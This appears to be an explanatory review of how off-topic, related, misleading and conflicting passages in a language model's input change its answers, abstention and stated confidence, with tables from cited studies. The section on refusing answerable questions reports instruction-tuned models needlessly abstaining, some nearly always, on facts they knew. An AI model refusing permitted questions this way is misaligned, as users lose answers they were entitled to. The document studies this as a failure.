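# Irrelevant, misleading and conflicting context as distinct kinds of language model distractor

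## What kinds of distractor are there, and what counts as a confident error?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers a question by writing a likely continuation. Its input often includes more than the question, such as a report the user pasted in or a few web passages that a search program added. A distractor is a passage in that input that can lead the model away from the right answer.

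Researchers use "distractor" loosely, along with "noise" and "irrelevant context". The label has covered passages on an unrelated topic, passages on the right topic that don't contain the answer, true passages that make a wrong answer seem well supported, and passages that contradict what the model learned in training. These kinds are worth distinguishing because they can affect models differently. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of how models read one relevant document among distracting ones, draws on earlier findings that the harm depends on how a passage relates to the question, and that some off-topic documents even help.

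### How supplied text meets what the model has learned

Many language model systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever, which is a search program, scores the documents in a collection against the question, and software adds the best few to the prompt before the model answers. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of such systems, writes the probability of an answer y to a question x as P(y | x) for a model on its own and P(y | x, d) for a model given a retrieved document d. The document isn't labelled as true or relevant, so the model has to infer from the text alone whether it is useful.

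*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026) describes how tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning also accumulate in the input of an agent, a system that works through many steps on its own. The AI company Anthropic counts standing instructions and message history as part of the same input. An old conversation can therefore be a distractor. In one test condition in *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) put a random, unrelated chat next to each problem and measured how far the scores fell.

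Stored knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without a supplied text. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that this knowledge is implicit in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes it costly to update and hard to trace to a source. Researchers can't read it directly, so they ask the model a question without any supplied text and record the closed-book answer as a sample of what it has stored. That answer can change with the wording of the question, because a model's stored knowledge can contain conflicts, as *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes.

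A language model's answer can draw on both stored knowledge and supplied text, and modest changes in the input shift the balance between them. In the preprint *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one sentence containing a substitute answer before each of 450 questions, mostly about things like who directed or wrote a given work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the substitute answer 99.1% of the time, but 85.1% when the chat history already contained the model's own closed-book answer. The second prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, so the history may not explain the whole drop.

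### One question, four passages

Suppose a model is asked closed-book, "In which year did the Eiffel Tower open?" and correctly answers 1889. It then gets the same question with one of these passages.

| Passage | On the subject? | Makes a wrong answer look supported? | Asserts an answer other than the closed-book answer? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The small intestine absorbs most of the nutrients in food." | No | No | No | Off-topic passage |
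| "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall, and painters regularly recoat its iron." | Yes | No | No | Related passage without the answer |
| "In 1900 crowds came to Paris for the great exhibition, where the Eiffel Tower was an attraction." | Yes | Yes, 1900 | No | Misleading passage |
| "The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1891." | Yes | Yes, 1891 | Yes | Conflicting passage |

An off-topic passage, such as the one on digestion, is about a different subject from the question and offers no answer to it. A related passage without the answer is about the question's subject but neither states the answer nor supports a wrong one. For example, the height and the paint are details about the right tower, but they don't indicate the year.

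A misleading passage makes a wrong answer look supported without contradicting anything the model has stored. The exhibition passage is true and compatible with an opening in 1889, but the only year it mentions appears right next to the tower, so a reader looking for a year could mistake it for the opening date. A conflicting passage asserts a different answer from the one the model gives without any passage, as the sentence with 1891 does for this model.

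The three middle columns, read from left to right, determine a passage's category. A passage that is not on the subject is off-topic, and the sorting ends there. An on-topic passage that neither makes a wrong answer look supported nor contains the right answer is a related passage without the answer. If a passage asserts an answer other than the model's closed-book answer, it is conflicting. If it makes a wrong answer look supported without asserting such an answer, it is misleading.

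A conflicting passage may be true. Suppose a model is asked closed-book when the tower opened and answers 1887, the year construction began. A passage stating that the tower opened in 1889 contradicts that answer but supports no wrong answer. So the comparison with the closed-book answer has to cover every passage that gives an answer, right or wrong. A passage that states or entails the correct answer is an answering passage (many papers call it "gold"). If the model's closed-book answer is wrong, an answering passage is also a conflicting passage.

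Anyone who has the passage, the question and the right answer can judge whether the passage is on topic and whether it supports a wrong answer, without running a model. Whether the passage conflicts also depends on what the model would answer without it. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) measured how much this varies between models. They collected each model's closed-book answers, then discarded the questions it got right and any answers that the accompanying document supported. They counted the rest as conflicts. On their 12,836-question version of Natural Questions, the same documents conflicted with Llama2-7B on 54% of questions, Mistral-7B on 51% and Mixtral-8x7B on 39%. On TriviaQA, another question set, the shares were 33%, 27% and 15%. These models are old and the percentages will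 have dated, but the spread is enough to show that a document can't be labelled "conflicting" for all models.

A smaller study shows the same thing with false passages. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, drew 100 questions from a set about common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly closed-book, and LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 49. A passage that contradicts the correct answer therefore contradicts GPT-4o's own answer in 74 cases and LLaMA-3.1-8B's in 49. In the remaining cases, the false claim may differ from the model's own wrong answer or match it. If it matches, the passage is misleading but does not conflict with the model's answer.

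Take an obscure question, such as how many stairs lead up to the platforms of the Petřín Lookout Tower in Prague. The answer is 299, but suppose a passage gives 312. For a model that has 299 stored, this passage conflicts. For a model that replies "I don't know" to the bare question, the same passage is misleading, because there is no closed-book answer to contradict. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), an early study of conflict, discards questions to which the model replies "Unknown" and keeps the ones it gets wrong, on the ground that the wrong answer is stored too. That seems right in principle, but models often guess, and a guess that changes from run to run is poor evidence of a stored answer. An experimenter therefore has to decide how stable an answer must be before it counts.

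A passage's label also doesn't determine how much it distracts a particular model. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) tell a model to answer from a passage or else output a fixed no-answer reply, and score the passage as one minus the probability of that reply. The scores depend on the model, though they correlate highly across the seven models in the study. The exhibition passage could fool one model but not another, and its label would still be "misleading" for both.

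### Border cases

Some questions can only be answered by combining passages. Suppose the question is when a tower opened. One passage says it opened two years after construction began, and another says construction began in 1887. Together they give the answer, 1889. Alone, the first gives no year, and the second is misleading because the only year it gives is the wrong answer, even though the first passage is no use without it. In such cases the label applies to the set of passages, not to each passage separately.

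Related and misleading passages are the hardest kinds to tell apart. The Petřín tower dates from 1891 and resembles the Eiffel Tower. A passage that mentions both facts is true but offers a tempting year, so it counts as misleading here. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, would class it as "relevant" noise, in a subgroup for passages with the right kind of relation but the wrong entity. Labelling schemes differ on such passages. Hedging and negation also make passages hard to classify. "The tower may have opened in 1891" is misleading because it supports a wrong answer, even though it doesn't assert it. "It is a common mistake that the tower opened in 1891" supports no wrong answer when read properly, so it counts as a related passage without the answer, even if a model copies the year from it.

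True passages that contradict the model deserve a clear place in the classification, because calling them "distractors" hides that they can correct its errors. In an example from Kortukov and colleagues, a model asked without any context which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873 answers malaria, while a biographical passage correctly gives cholera. When facts change, the model may have learned nothing false. It may name the person who held an office at the time of its training data, and following a newer document that names the successor corrects the answer. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, separates static facts from temporal ones, which change over time, and disputable ones, which change with the point of view. According to the results of *Task Matters* (2025), how far a model should trust a conflicting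 passage depends on whether the task calls for the document or for stored knowledge.

Conflict between passages can be identified without a closed-book answer from the model. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) say that passages conflict if a person who answers the question from each passage separately gives at least two different answers. They ran unambiguous questions through Google Search, had annotators read up to ten results for each, and found conflicts for about 25% of the questions. Augenstein, reporting on real evidence for checking claims, calls knowledge conflicts rare in retrieved text. I would not expect the two findings to match, because Liu, Ning and colleagues count a conflict whenever any two of up to ten search results give different answers. Some differences are also harmless, and *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025)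 separates complementary information from outdated or false claims and from differing opinions. Two passages that give 1889 and 1891 conflict with each other whatever answer the model has stored, while a stored answer of 1889 conflicts with one of them and a stored answer of 1887 conflicts with both.

### Confidence, abstention and confident error

Verbal confidence is the probability of being right that a model states in words or numbers, as in "1889, 90% sure". Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to its answer. A model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece, so multiplying the probabilities of the pieces that make up "1889" gives its answer probability without asking the model how sure it is. According to *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), both measures are often poorly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the model is right.

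Different measures of confidence can also show distractors having different effects. Lee and colleagues found that the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread over possible continuations, grew as they added distractors, which suggests falling confidence. But in the *NOVA* experiments, Liu and colleagues found that stated confidence stayed level or rose when they put unhelpful or false passages beside one that contained the answer. The models and tasks differ, so these results don't clearly contradict each other, but a claim that distractors make models "more confident" is hard to interpret without knowing the measure. Yigit-Sert instead assessed tone, grading by hand how assertive the wording was on a three-point scale.

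Models tend to be overconfident even without a distractor. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average, with the largest excess on hard tasks and some underconfidence on the easiest. A model's reported confidence may partly reflect how famous the subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports higher self-ratings for famous subjects, while among obscure ones, having the fact right beforehand explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Any effect of a distractor therefore has to be measured against the same model's confidence without it.

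Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the information is insufficient. Whether a model should abstain depends on its instructions. A model told to answer only from the passage on height and paint should abstain, but one that may also use its stored knowledge should answer 1889. The distraction score of Amiraz and colleagues counts any reply other than abstention, even a correct 1889 from memory, so they read it as a ranking of passages for the same question.

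A confident error is a wrong answer with confidence above a stated threshold, for instance 80%. Two summary measures go with it. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is a group, |Bₘ| is its size and N is the number of answers. A perfect score is 0. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

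### Ten answers worked through

Suppose a model answers ten questions, first with an answering passage alone and then with a distractor added. The numbers are invented.

| | Answering passage alone | Distractor added |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 90% confidence | 5 right, 0 wrong | 6 right, 2 wrong |
| Answers at 60% confidence | 2 right, 1 wrong | 1 right, 1 wrong |
| Answers at 20% confidence | 0 right, 2 wrong | none |
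| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 67% | 84% |
| Confident errors (above 80%) | 0 | 2 |
| ECE | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.60 |

With the answering passage alone, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 in the 90% group, about 0.07 in the 60% group and 0.20 in the 20% group. Weighted by group size, the average gap is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.11. AUROC compares each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 19 of the 21 pairs and ties in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 20/21, or 0.95.

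After the distractor is added, the gaps are 0.15 in the 90% group and 0.10 in the 60% group, so ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14. The right answer now has the higher confidence in only 6 of the 21 pairs, ties in 13 and has the lower confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives 12.5/21, or about 0.60.

Accuracy has not changed and ECE has barely changed, but someone who acts on every answer rated above 80% used to be right on all five and is now wrong on two of eight. AUROC detects this change, though it doesn't measure the level of confidence. ECE does, but it doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence is useless for telling which answers to check. Abstentions also complicate the count. If the model had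 declined the two questions it rated at 20%, its accuracy over the answers given would have been 7/8, even though it got no more questions right.

A passage can raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer without changing any of its answers. Accuracy then stays the same, but AUROC can fall, because it depends on how confidence ranks across questions. Verbal confidence is especially vulnerable because the model writes it from the same input as the answer. Confidence may also do little to separate right answers from wrong ones to begin with. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds no clear distinction between the confidence models assign to each.

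In *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia, and the average ECE over four question sets was between 0.41 and 0.58. The 95% margins were about ±0.035 on sets of 800 questions and ±0.08 on a set of 150, so small differences on small sets mean very little.

### What each kind should do, if the definitions are any guide

The definitions suggest a pattern for each kind. What follows is a hypothesis, and any part of it may fail.

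An off-topic passage contains no information about any answer, so it should leave accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, and the few errors it causes should be spread across different wrong answers. A related passage without the answer gives the model nothing to copy. It should do the most harm when the model has little relevant knowledge stored, by prompting it to guess instead of abstaining, and familiar names should make it somewhat more confident in the guess.

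Misleading passages should produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, such as 1900, and with high confidence, because the passage appears to support the error. Conflicting passages should split the replies between the passage's answer and the closed-book answer, with the model keeping its closed-book answer most often for well-known facts. Context-following, in which the model gives the passage's answer instead of its closed-book answer, turns right answers into confident errors when the passage is false and corrects the model's mistakes when the passage is true.

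## What does an off-topic passage do to a model's answer and confidence?

Adding a few off-topic passages to a prompt can raise a model's accuracy, even though they contribute nothing to the answer. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) gave models a question and the passage that answers it, then added passages drawn at random from Wikipedia. Some models got more questions right with the random passages added.

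### The random-document experiments

The questions were 10,000 real Google queries with short answers. The random passages came from a collection of 21 million, so nearly all were off-topic. The model was instructed to extract an answer of at most five tokens (words or parts of words), or to reply "NO-RES" if no document had the answer. Replies were cut off after 15 tokens and counted as correct if they contained an accepted answer.

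Even then, the results were mixed. With the answering passage right next to the question, adding four random passages raised MPT's accuracy from 21.5% to 29.3%. Llama2 fell from 56.4% to 48.6% with one random passage, recovered with six and reached 58.6% with fourteen. Falcon never improved, and fell from 43.3% to 37.0% with eight. When the answering passage instead came first, far from the question, four random passages cut Llama2's accuracy to 31.1%. Random passages therefore did some harm in this study.

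The paper's best-known figure, a gain of up to 35%, comes from a different test. Llama2 received four documents from a search program, with no guarantee that any held the answer, and its accuracy was 18.7%. Adding fifteen random passages raised it to 25.3%. Posts from Reddit also raised accuracy, as did strings of random words, which contain no useful information. Cuconasu and colleagues guessed that the extra text corrects a fault in attention, the mechanism that weighs the parts of the input against each other. When attention concentrates on too few tokens, output can degenerate, and padding might spread it out again.

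Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, found a more mundane explanation for much of the effect. They repeated the original experiments and got nearly the same numbers. Then they changed the settings one at a time, always keeping the passage that contained the answer next to the question. The table gives accuracy with no random passages and with fourteen.

| Settings | Llama2, none → 14 | Llama3, none → 14 |
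|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15-token limit | 60.9% → 61.0% | 14.6% → 67.9% |
| Chat format added | 9.1% → 22.9% | 67.5% → 35.2% |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7% → 68.9% | 77.7% → 80.8% |
| Instruction reworded | 81.3% → 78.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% |

Adding random passages raised Llama3's accuracy from 14.6% to 67.9%, mostly by getting it to write an answer rather than by helping it find one. Without them, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a copy of the five-token rule, and 98.5% of those counted as errors.

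Using the chat format from the models' training caused a different problem. Llama2 began replies with phrases like "Here is the answer for doc" and hit the 15-token limit before giving the answer. Llama3's replies were cut off this way more often with random passages than without them, so the passages now appeared very harmful. Even with a 100-token limit and no random passages, about half of Llama2's errors included "NO-RES", although the prompt contained the answer.

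The last row of the table shows results without the five-token rule or the "NO-RES" option. There, the five models in the study lost between 0.2 and 2.6 percentage points when given fourteen random passages. Under a second rewording, which invited models to say they were unsure, Qwen2.5 gained about two points and Llama2 lost five, so the prompt still matters. Numerical precision doesn't seem to matter. The models in the 2024 study were compressed to save memory, but the effect also appeared without compression.

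Mazuryk and colleagues did not use the improved prompt to rerun the search-results test that showed the 35% gain. Output faults are a likely cause of that gain too, but this is an inference from the other test. The faults also matter when counting confident errors, because a reply that stops before giving an answer counts as wrong even though the model hasn't committed to one.

### Refusing a question the model can answer

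Unrelated text does much more damage when the model has to rely on stored knowledge because the prompt contains no passage it can copy the answer from.

In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked six models about single facts and kept only the questions each model had answered correctly. They then repeated those questions with one to four unrelated passages in the prompt. The questions were multiple choice with an "unknown" option, and even the mildest instruction told the model to combine the passages with its own knowledge. On one set of factual questions, four of the models chose "unknown" 48% to 55% of the time, and Qwen2-7B chose it 81% of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview, the only reasoning model in the group, chose it 6% of the time.

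These refusals were needless, because each model had just given the right answer and was allowed to use it. The models still had the knowledge, since "unknown" answers fell below 5% for all six when the prompt instructed them to write out what they knew before answering.

Cheng and colleagues give a larger figure for scientific knowledge, where models disregarded their trained answer in "more than 60%" of cases. They present it as an example of suppression in general and don't break it down by kind of passage. Jeripity Venkata applies this figure too broadly, citing it for three domains of knowledge and illustrating it with a passage on medieval poetry placed before a question about a film. Cheng and colleagues also found that models used their stored knowledge more readily beside unrelated passages than beside contradicting or partly helpful ones.

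Their unrelated passages weren't fully off-topic either. A question about one person's occupation came with text that also concerned occupations. Such a passage can contain a wrong answer of the right type, which makes it closer to a misleading passage. The 60% figure is therefore poor evidence about off-topic text, and even the "unknown" rates may partly reflect passages that weren't truly off-topic.

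In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) used passages that had less in common with the question. They took each random document from a search program's results for a different question. They compared a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the version its developer then trained to follow instructions. The table shows how Gemma3-27B responded with one random document in the prompt, separately for trivia questions it could and could not answer closed-book.

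| Model and questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, answerable closed-book | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| Instruction-tuned, answerable closed-book | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| Base, not answerable closed-book | 15.6% | 65.4% | 19.0% |
| Instruction-tuned, not answerable closed-book | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |

Given the same document, the base and tuned versions fail in opposite ways. On questions the model can't answer, the base version guesses and is usually wrong, while the tuned version abstains, as a user would want. But the tuned version also abstains on nearly every question it knows the answer to. It rarely gives a wrong answer to either kind of question.

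Gemma is an extreme example. When given a random document, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B still correctly answered 38.8% and 33.9% of the trivia questions they could answer without any document. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, all three models' accuracy fell below 1%.

Such a refusal is a mistake only if the model may use its stored knowledge. Cheng and colleagues provide clearer evidence on this point because their models were explicitly allowed to use it, though Yeh and Li's passages are more clearly off-topic. Together, the two studies indicate that needless refusal is the main failure for tuned models given unrelated text and no passage containing the answer.

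### What changes inside the model

Yeh and Li also looked at hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. They compared the state of the last token in the prompt, which feeds directly into the first token of the reply, with the state for the question alone.

An off-topic document moved this state a long way, often further than a document with the answer did. For Qwen3-Next-80B, a simple classifier applied to the state distinguished prompts with a random document from prompts with no document, with 97% to 100% accuracy depending on the question set. In Llama4-17B, the states for random documents had formed a separate cluster by layer 23, while those for helpful documents and for related but unhelpful ones stayed mixed until around layer 35.

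The larger the shift, the more likely the model was to abstain. Yeh and Li interpret this as the model recognising that the document is useless and moving into a refusal mode. That may be right, but the shift could also simply reflect the model preparing to refuse, since a model about to write "The document does not mention" must already be in a different state from one about to write a name. The base models fit either interpretation, as they showed little shift and seldom abstained. To find out whether the shift causes the refusals, researchers would have to alter the state directly and see what the model then writes.

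When one helpful document was present, adding three random ones changed accuracy little. On the trivia questions that each model could answer closed-book, accuracy moved from 90.4% to 87.7% for Gemma3-27B, from 89.8% to 90.6% for Llama4-17B and from 93.8% to 93.6% for Qwen3-Next-80B. This agrees with the small losses Mazuryk and colleagues found with their improved prompt. One exception was Gemma's drop from 72.7% to 58.3% on a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

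### Shorter reasoning, higher confidence

Off-topic text can also lower accuracy on problems that call for reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five models that write a long reasoning trace before answering. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, under the heading "Old data", in front of 400 olympiad-level maths problems. All five models scored lower and wrote shorter traces. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and its traces shrank from about 24,200 tokens to 11,900. Gemini 3 Flash Preview lost 2.5 points, and its traces shrank by 14%.

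The paper's headline figure, traces up to 74% shorter, comes from another condition, in which the model had already solved an unrelated problem in the same chat. (Lee and colleagues used random chat histories in a similar way in *Lost in the Noise*.) Gemini 3 Flash Preview's traces were 74% shorter on a set of graduate-level science questions, but its accuracy only fell from 89.6% to 88.7%, so a shorter trace is not necessarily a worse one. In a closer analysis of two models on a sample of the maths problems, the harm was mainly on the medium and hard ones.

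When the prompt included Shakespeare's plays, most of the reasoning Qwen3-32B left out was checking. On a set of school competition problems, it reached its first candidate answer about 12% sooner, and the part of the trace after that answer was 36% shorter. The traces hardly mention Shakespeare, though a few include a brief remark about whether the problem comes from *Coriolanus*.

A shorter trace might mean the reasoning went differently from the start. To rule that out, Rodionov and colleagues took traces that were almost finished, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model rewrite the ending under different contexts. With the problem alone, the model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front of the same traces, it did so 46% of the time, and it wrote "wait" less than half as often.

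They tested confidence in the same way. They removed the last 64 tokens from a trace, inserted a request to rate the partial solution using one of ten confidence classes, and recorded how often the model chose the highest, "almost certain". The traces used in the results below were generated from the problem alone, so only the text placed before them varied.

| Text in front of the same traces | Rated "almost certain" |
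|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% |
| 128 tokens of Shakespeare added | 68.0% |
| An earlier unrelated problem in the chat | 78.4% |
| 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare added | 90.4% |

The reasoning is the same in every row, so the extra confidence can't come from better reasoning. The effect also appeared when the model had seen only half of the trace, where the share of top ratings rose from 38.0% to 57.8%. The effect was smaller with a numerical scale (85.9% against 90.4%), partly because the model already gave the top score so often. This broadly matches *NOVA*, where stated confidence stayed level or rose when the context included unhelpful passages.

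The higher ratings don't show that the model made more confident errors, because Rodionov and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with the accuracy of the answers. The problems are easy for current models, and a much smaller model in the same study solved about 95% of them. If Qwen3-32B does as well, "almost certain" is often the correct rating, and the plays may have pushed its confidence closer to its accuracy. The test does show that verbal confidence can respond to text that has no bearing on the solution. To show that off-topic text produces confident errors, someone would have to repeat the test on hard problems and score the answers.

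It isn't clear that these effects occur because the passage is off-topic. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and proofs, two models shortened their reasoning and lost accuracy by almost the same amounts as they had with Shakespeare. The length of the text may matter more than its subject. Comparisons between kinds of distractor therefore need passages of the same length, so that an effect of length isn't mistaken for an effect of kind.

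Shorter reasoning doesn't account for all the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples padded with irrelevant text until its reasoning traces were nearly as long with Shakespeare in the prompt as without. Its accuracy still dropped from 96.1% to 93.8% when Shakespeare was added. In another test, they took traces that Gemma 4 31B had written with the plays in its prompt and added "Wait, let's check everything again." Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still there and to 71.8% with them removed. The plays seem to make checking less effective as well as rarer.

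### How the wrong answers should spread

Olympiad problems require an answer, so models mostly fail on them by giving wrong answers instead of refusing. Base models also give many wrong answers to factual questions. An off-topic passage doesn't supply the wrong answer in either case, so the error has to come from the model's own guesses or a slip in its reasoning, and it will vary across questions, runs and models. Errors made with a misleading passage should instead cluster around the wrong answer the passage supplies.

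One way to measure bunching is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question agree. If pₖ is the share of wrong answers that give answer k, that chance is

C = Σₖ pₖ²

In an invented example, a model answers the Eiffel Tower question many times, each time with a different off-topic passage, and makes ten errors: 1887 four times, 1890 three times, 1900 twice and 1878 once. C is then 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If the model instead sees the passage on the 1900 exhibition every time, nine of its ten errors might be 1900 and one 1887, which gives a C of 0.82.

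A low C isn't guaranteed, because a model may repeatedly give the same wrong answer. If it has stored 1887, it will answer 1887 with or without an off-topic passage. An off-topic passage should therefore leave C about the same as in the closed-book test. An experiment also has to vary the passage, because a model that copies the year from an off-topic text about a bridge from 1923 will make the same mistake whenever the prompt includes that passage.

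Cuconasu et al., Mazuryk et al., Cheng et al., Yeh and Li, and Rodionov et al. all report how many answers were right, and some also count refusals or faulty outputs. None reports how the wrong answers were distributed, so their results don't test the prediction. It would be easier to test on base models. The tuned Gemma3-27B gave wrong answers to fewer than 2% of the trivia questions with a random document, which leaves very few wrong answers to analyze, while its base version got 65.4% of the harder ones wrong.

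## What happens when a passage is on the topic but lacks the answer?

Unrelated text mostly makes instruction-tuned models refuse to answer. A passage on the right subject might instead make them guess when they should abstain. The proposed mechanism is that the passage contains names and terms from the question, which signal to the model that an answer is available. Similarly, someone who wants to know when the Eiffel Tower opened, and gets a page full of details about the tower, would expect the page to include the year.

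### Early evidence

Researchers first used arithmetic problems to test whether related text distracts models more than unrelated text. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) built GSM-IC, a set of school maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added to each. They varied the sentence's topic and how much it overlapped with the problem. In *How Easily Do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) added information ranging from unrelated to closely related, and found that closely related information misled models more often. Neither set of additions is exactly like a related passage that merely lacks the answer. For instance, the irrelevant sentence in a maths problem often contains a number, which can mislead a model into using it in the calculation.

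Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a passage sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient otherwise. They labelled 115 question-passage pairs by hand, about 52 of which had insufficient passages. On those, the five models tested abstained 50% to 73% of the time and gave wrong answers from 15% (GPT-4o) to 40% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) of the time. With so few pairs, each rate is uncertain by about ten points or more. The insufficient category also includes passages that contradict themselves.

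Joren and colleagues also found that models abstain less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. But these figures pool sufficient and insufficient passages, and a model should abstain less when the passage contains the answer. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, where 77.4% of the passages were sufficient. A model that abstained on exactly the insufficient ones would abstain 22.6% of the time, so Gemini's 18.6% is weak evidence that insufficient passages encourage guessing.

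### Named, family-only and silent pages

A more careful test comes from Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*. They asked models which disease a drug treats, or in which disease doctors must not give it, and supplied a short extract about the drug. They sorted the extracts into three types:

- A named page gives the exact disease, such as familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited excess of fats in the blood.
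- A family-only page gives just a broader category, such as hyperlipidemia.
- A silent page is about the drug but gives neither the disease nor its category.

A silent page is a clear example of a related passage that lacks the answer. A family-only page also lacks the answer but contains partial evidence about it.

Each question offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". The main analysis covers 481 questions whose wrong options are all closely related to the right disease in a medical classification. The table gives results for three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The last column shows how often each model declined to answer the same questions closed-book.

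| Model | Page | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Declined closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Named | 71.7% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Family-only | 26.5% | 18.1% | 55.3% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Silent | 13.8% | 2.5% | 83.8% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Named | 77.4% | 15.1% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Family-only | 37.2% | 44.7% | 18.1% | 6.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Silent | 30.6% | 24.4% | 45.0% | 11.2% |
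| Granite 3.1 8B | Named | 72.6% | 7.5% | 19.8% | 24.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | Family-only | 30.2% | 26.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | Silent | 15.0% | 10.0% | 75.0% | 47.5% |

All three models declined much less often with a family-only page than with a silent one, and gave more wrong answers. But they had also declined the family-only questions less often closed-book, so part of the gap comes from the questions. Rayeed and colleagues therefore subtracted each question's closed-book result before comparing the pages. Averaged over the three models, the change in abstention was:

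- silent page: +28.5 points
- family-only page: +14.7 points
- difference: 14.7 − 28.5 = −13.8 points (95% interval −20.3 to −7.5)

The headline finding, that family-only pages reduce abstention by 13.8 points, is relative to silent pages. Compared with having no page at all, family-only pages made the models abstain more often, but the increase was only about half as large as with silent pages.

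Wrong answers were also less common than in the closed-book condition, by 18.8 points with a silent page and 11.0 points with a family-only page. In this test, a related passage without the answer reduced guessing, although the definitions implied that it would increase it. Correct answers also fell, by 9.8 points. One possible reason is that including a passage implies that the answer should come from it, even though the prompt doesn't say so.

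The 13.8-point difference also varies a lot between models. It was 22.1 points for OLMo 2 and 18.2 for Granite, but only 1.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Rayeed and colleagues repeated the experiment with 900 questions about animals, such as which plant species a butterfly feeds on. Compared with closed-book answering, pages with no information about the answer raised abstention by 12.1 points, while pages that gave only the genus or family of the right species this time lowered it by 2.3. The drop came mainly from OLMo 2, whose abstention fell from 66.3% to 53.1%, while Granite's rose from 76.2% to 84.4%. Compared with the pages that had no information about the answer, the partial evidence added 11.6 points of wrong answers and 2.7 points of correct ones, about the ratio that random guessing among five species would give.

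The list of options may matter too. In a smaller test without options, with 40 questions per page type, the models abstained on about half of the silent pages and named a different disease on the rest. Some of those answers may be correct, since a drug can treat several diseases and the scoring accepted only one. On family-only pages, 17.5% to 45.0% of the replies gave the category as the answer, and none gave the exact disease.

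### Blurring the answer or deleting it

The comparison between page types uses different questions for each type, so Rayeed and colleagues also took 130 questions with a named page and edited the page in two ways. In one version they replaced the disease with its category ("familial hyperlipidemia" became "hyperlipidemia"). In the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. These are the averages for the same three models.

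| Version of the page | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.2% | 10.5% | 19.2% |
| Category in place of the disease | 49.3% | 20.0% | 30.8% |
| Sentences deleted | 36.9% | 14.9% | 48.2% |

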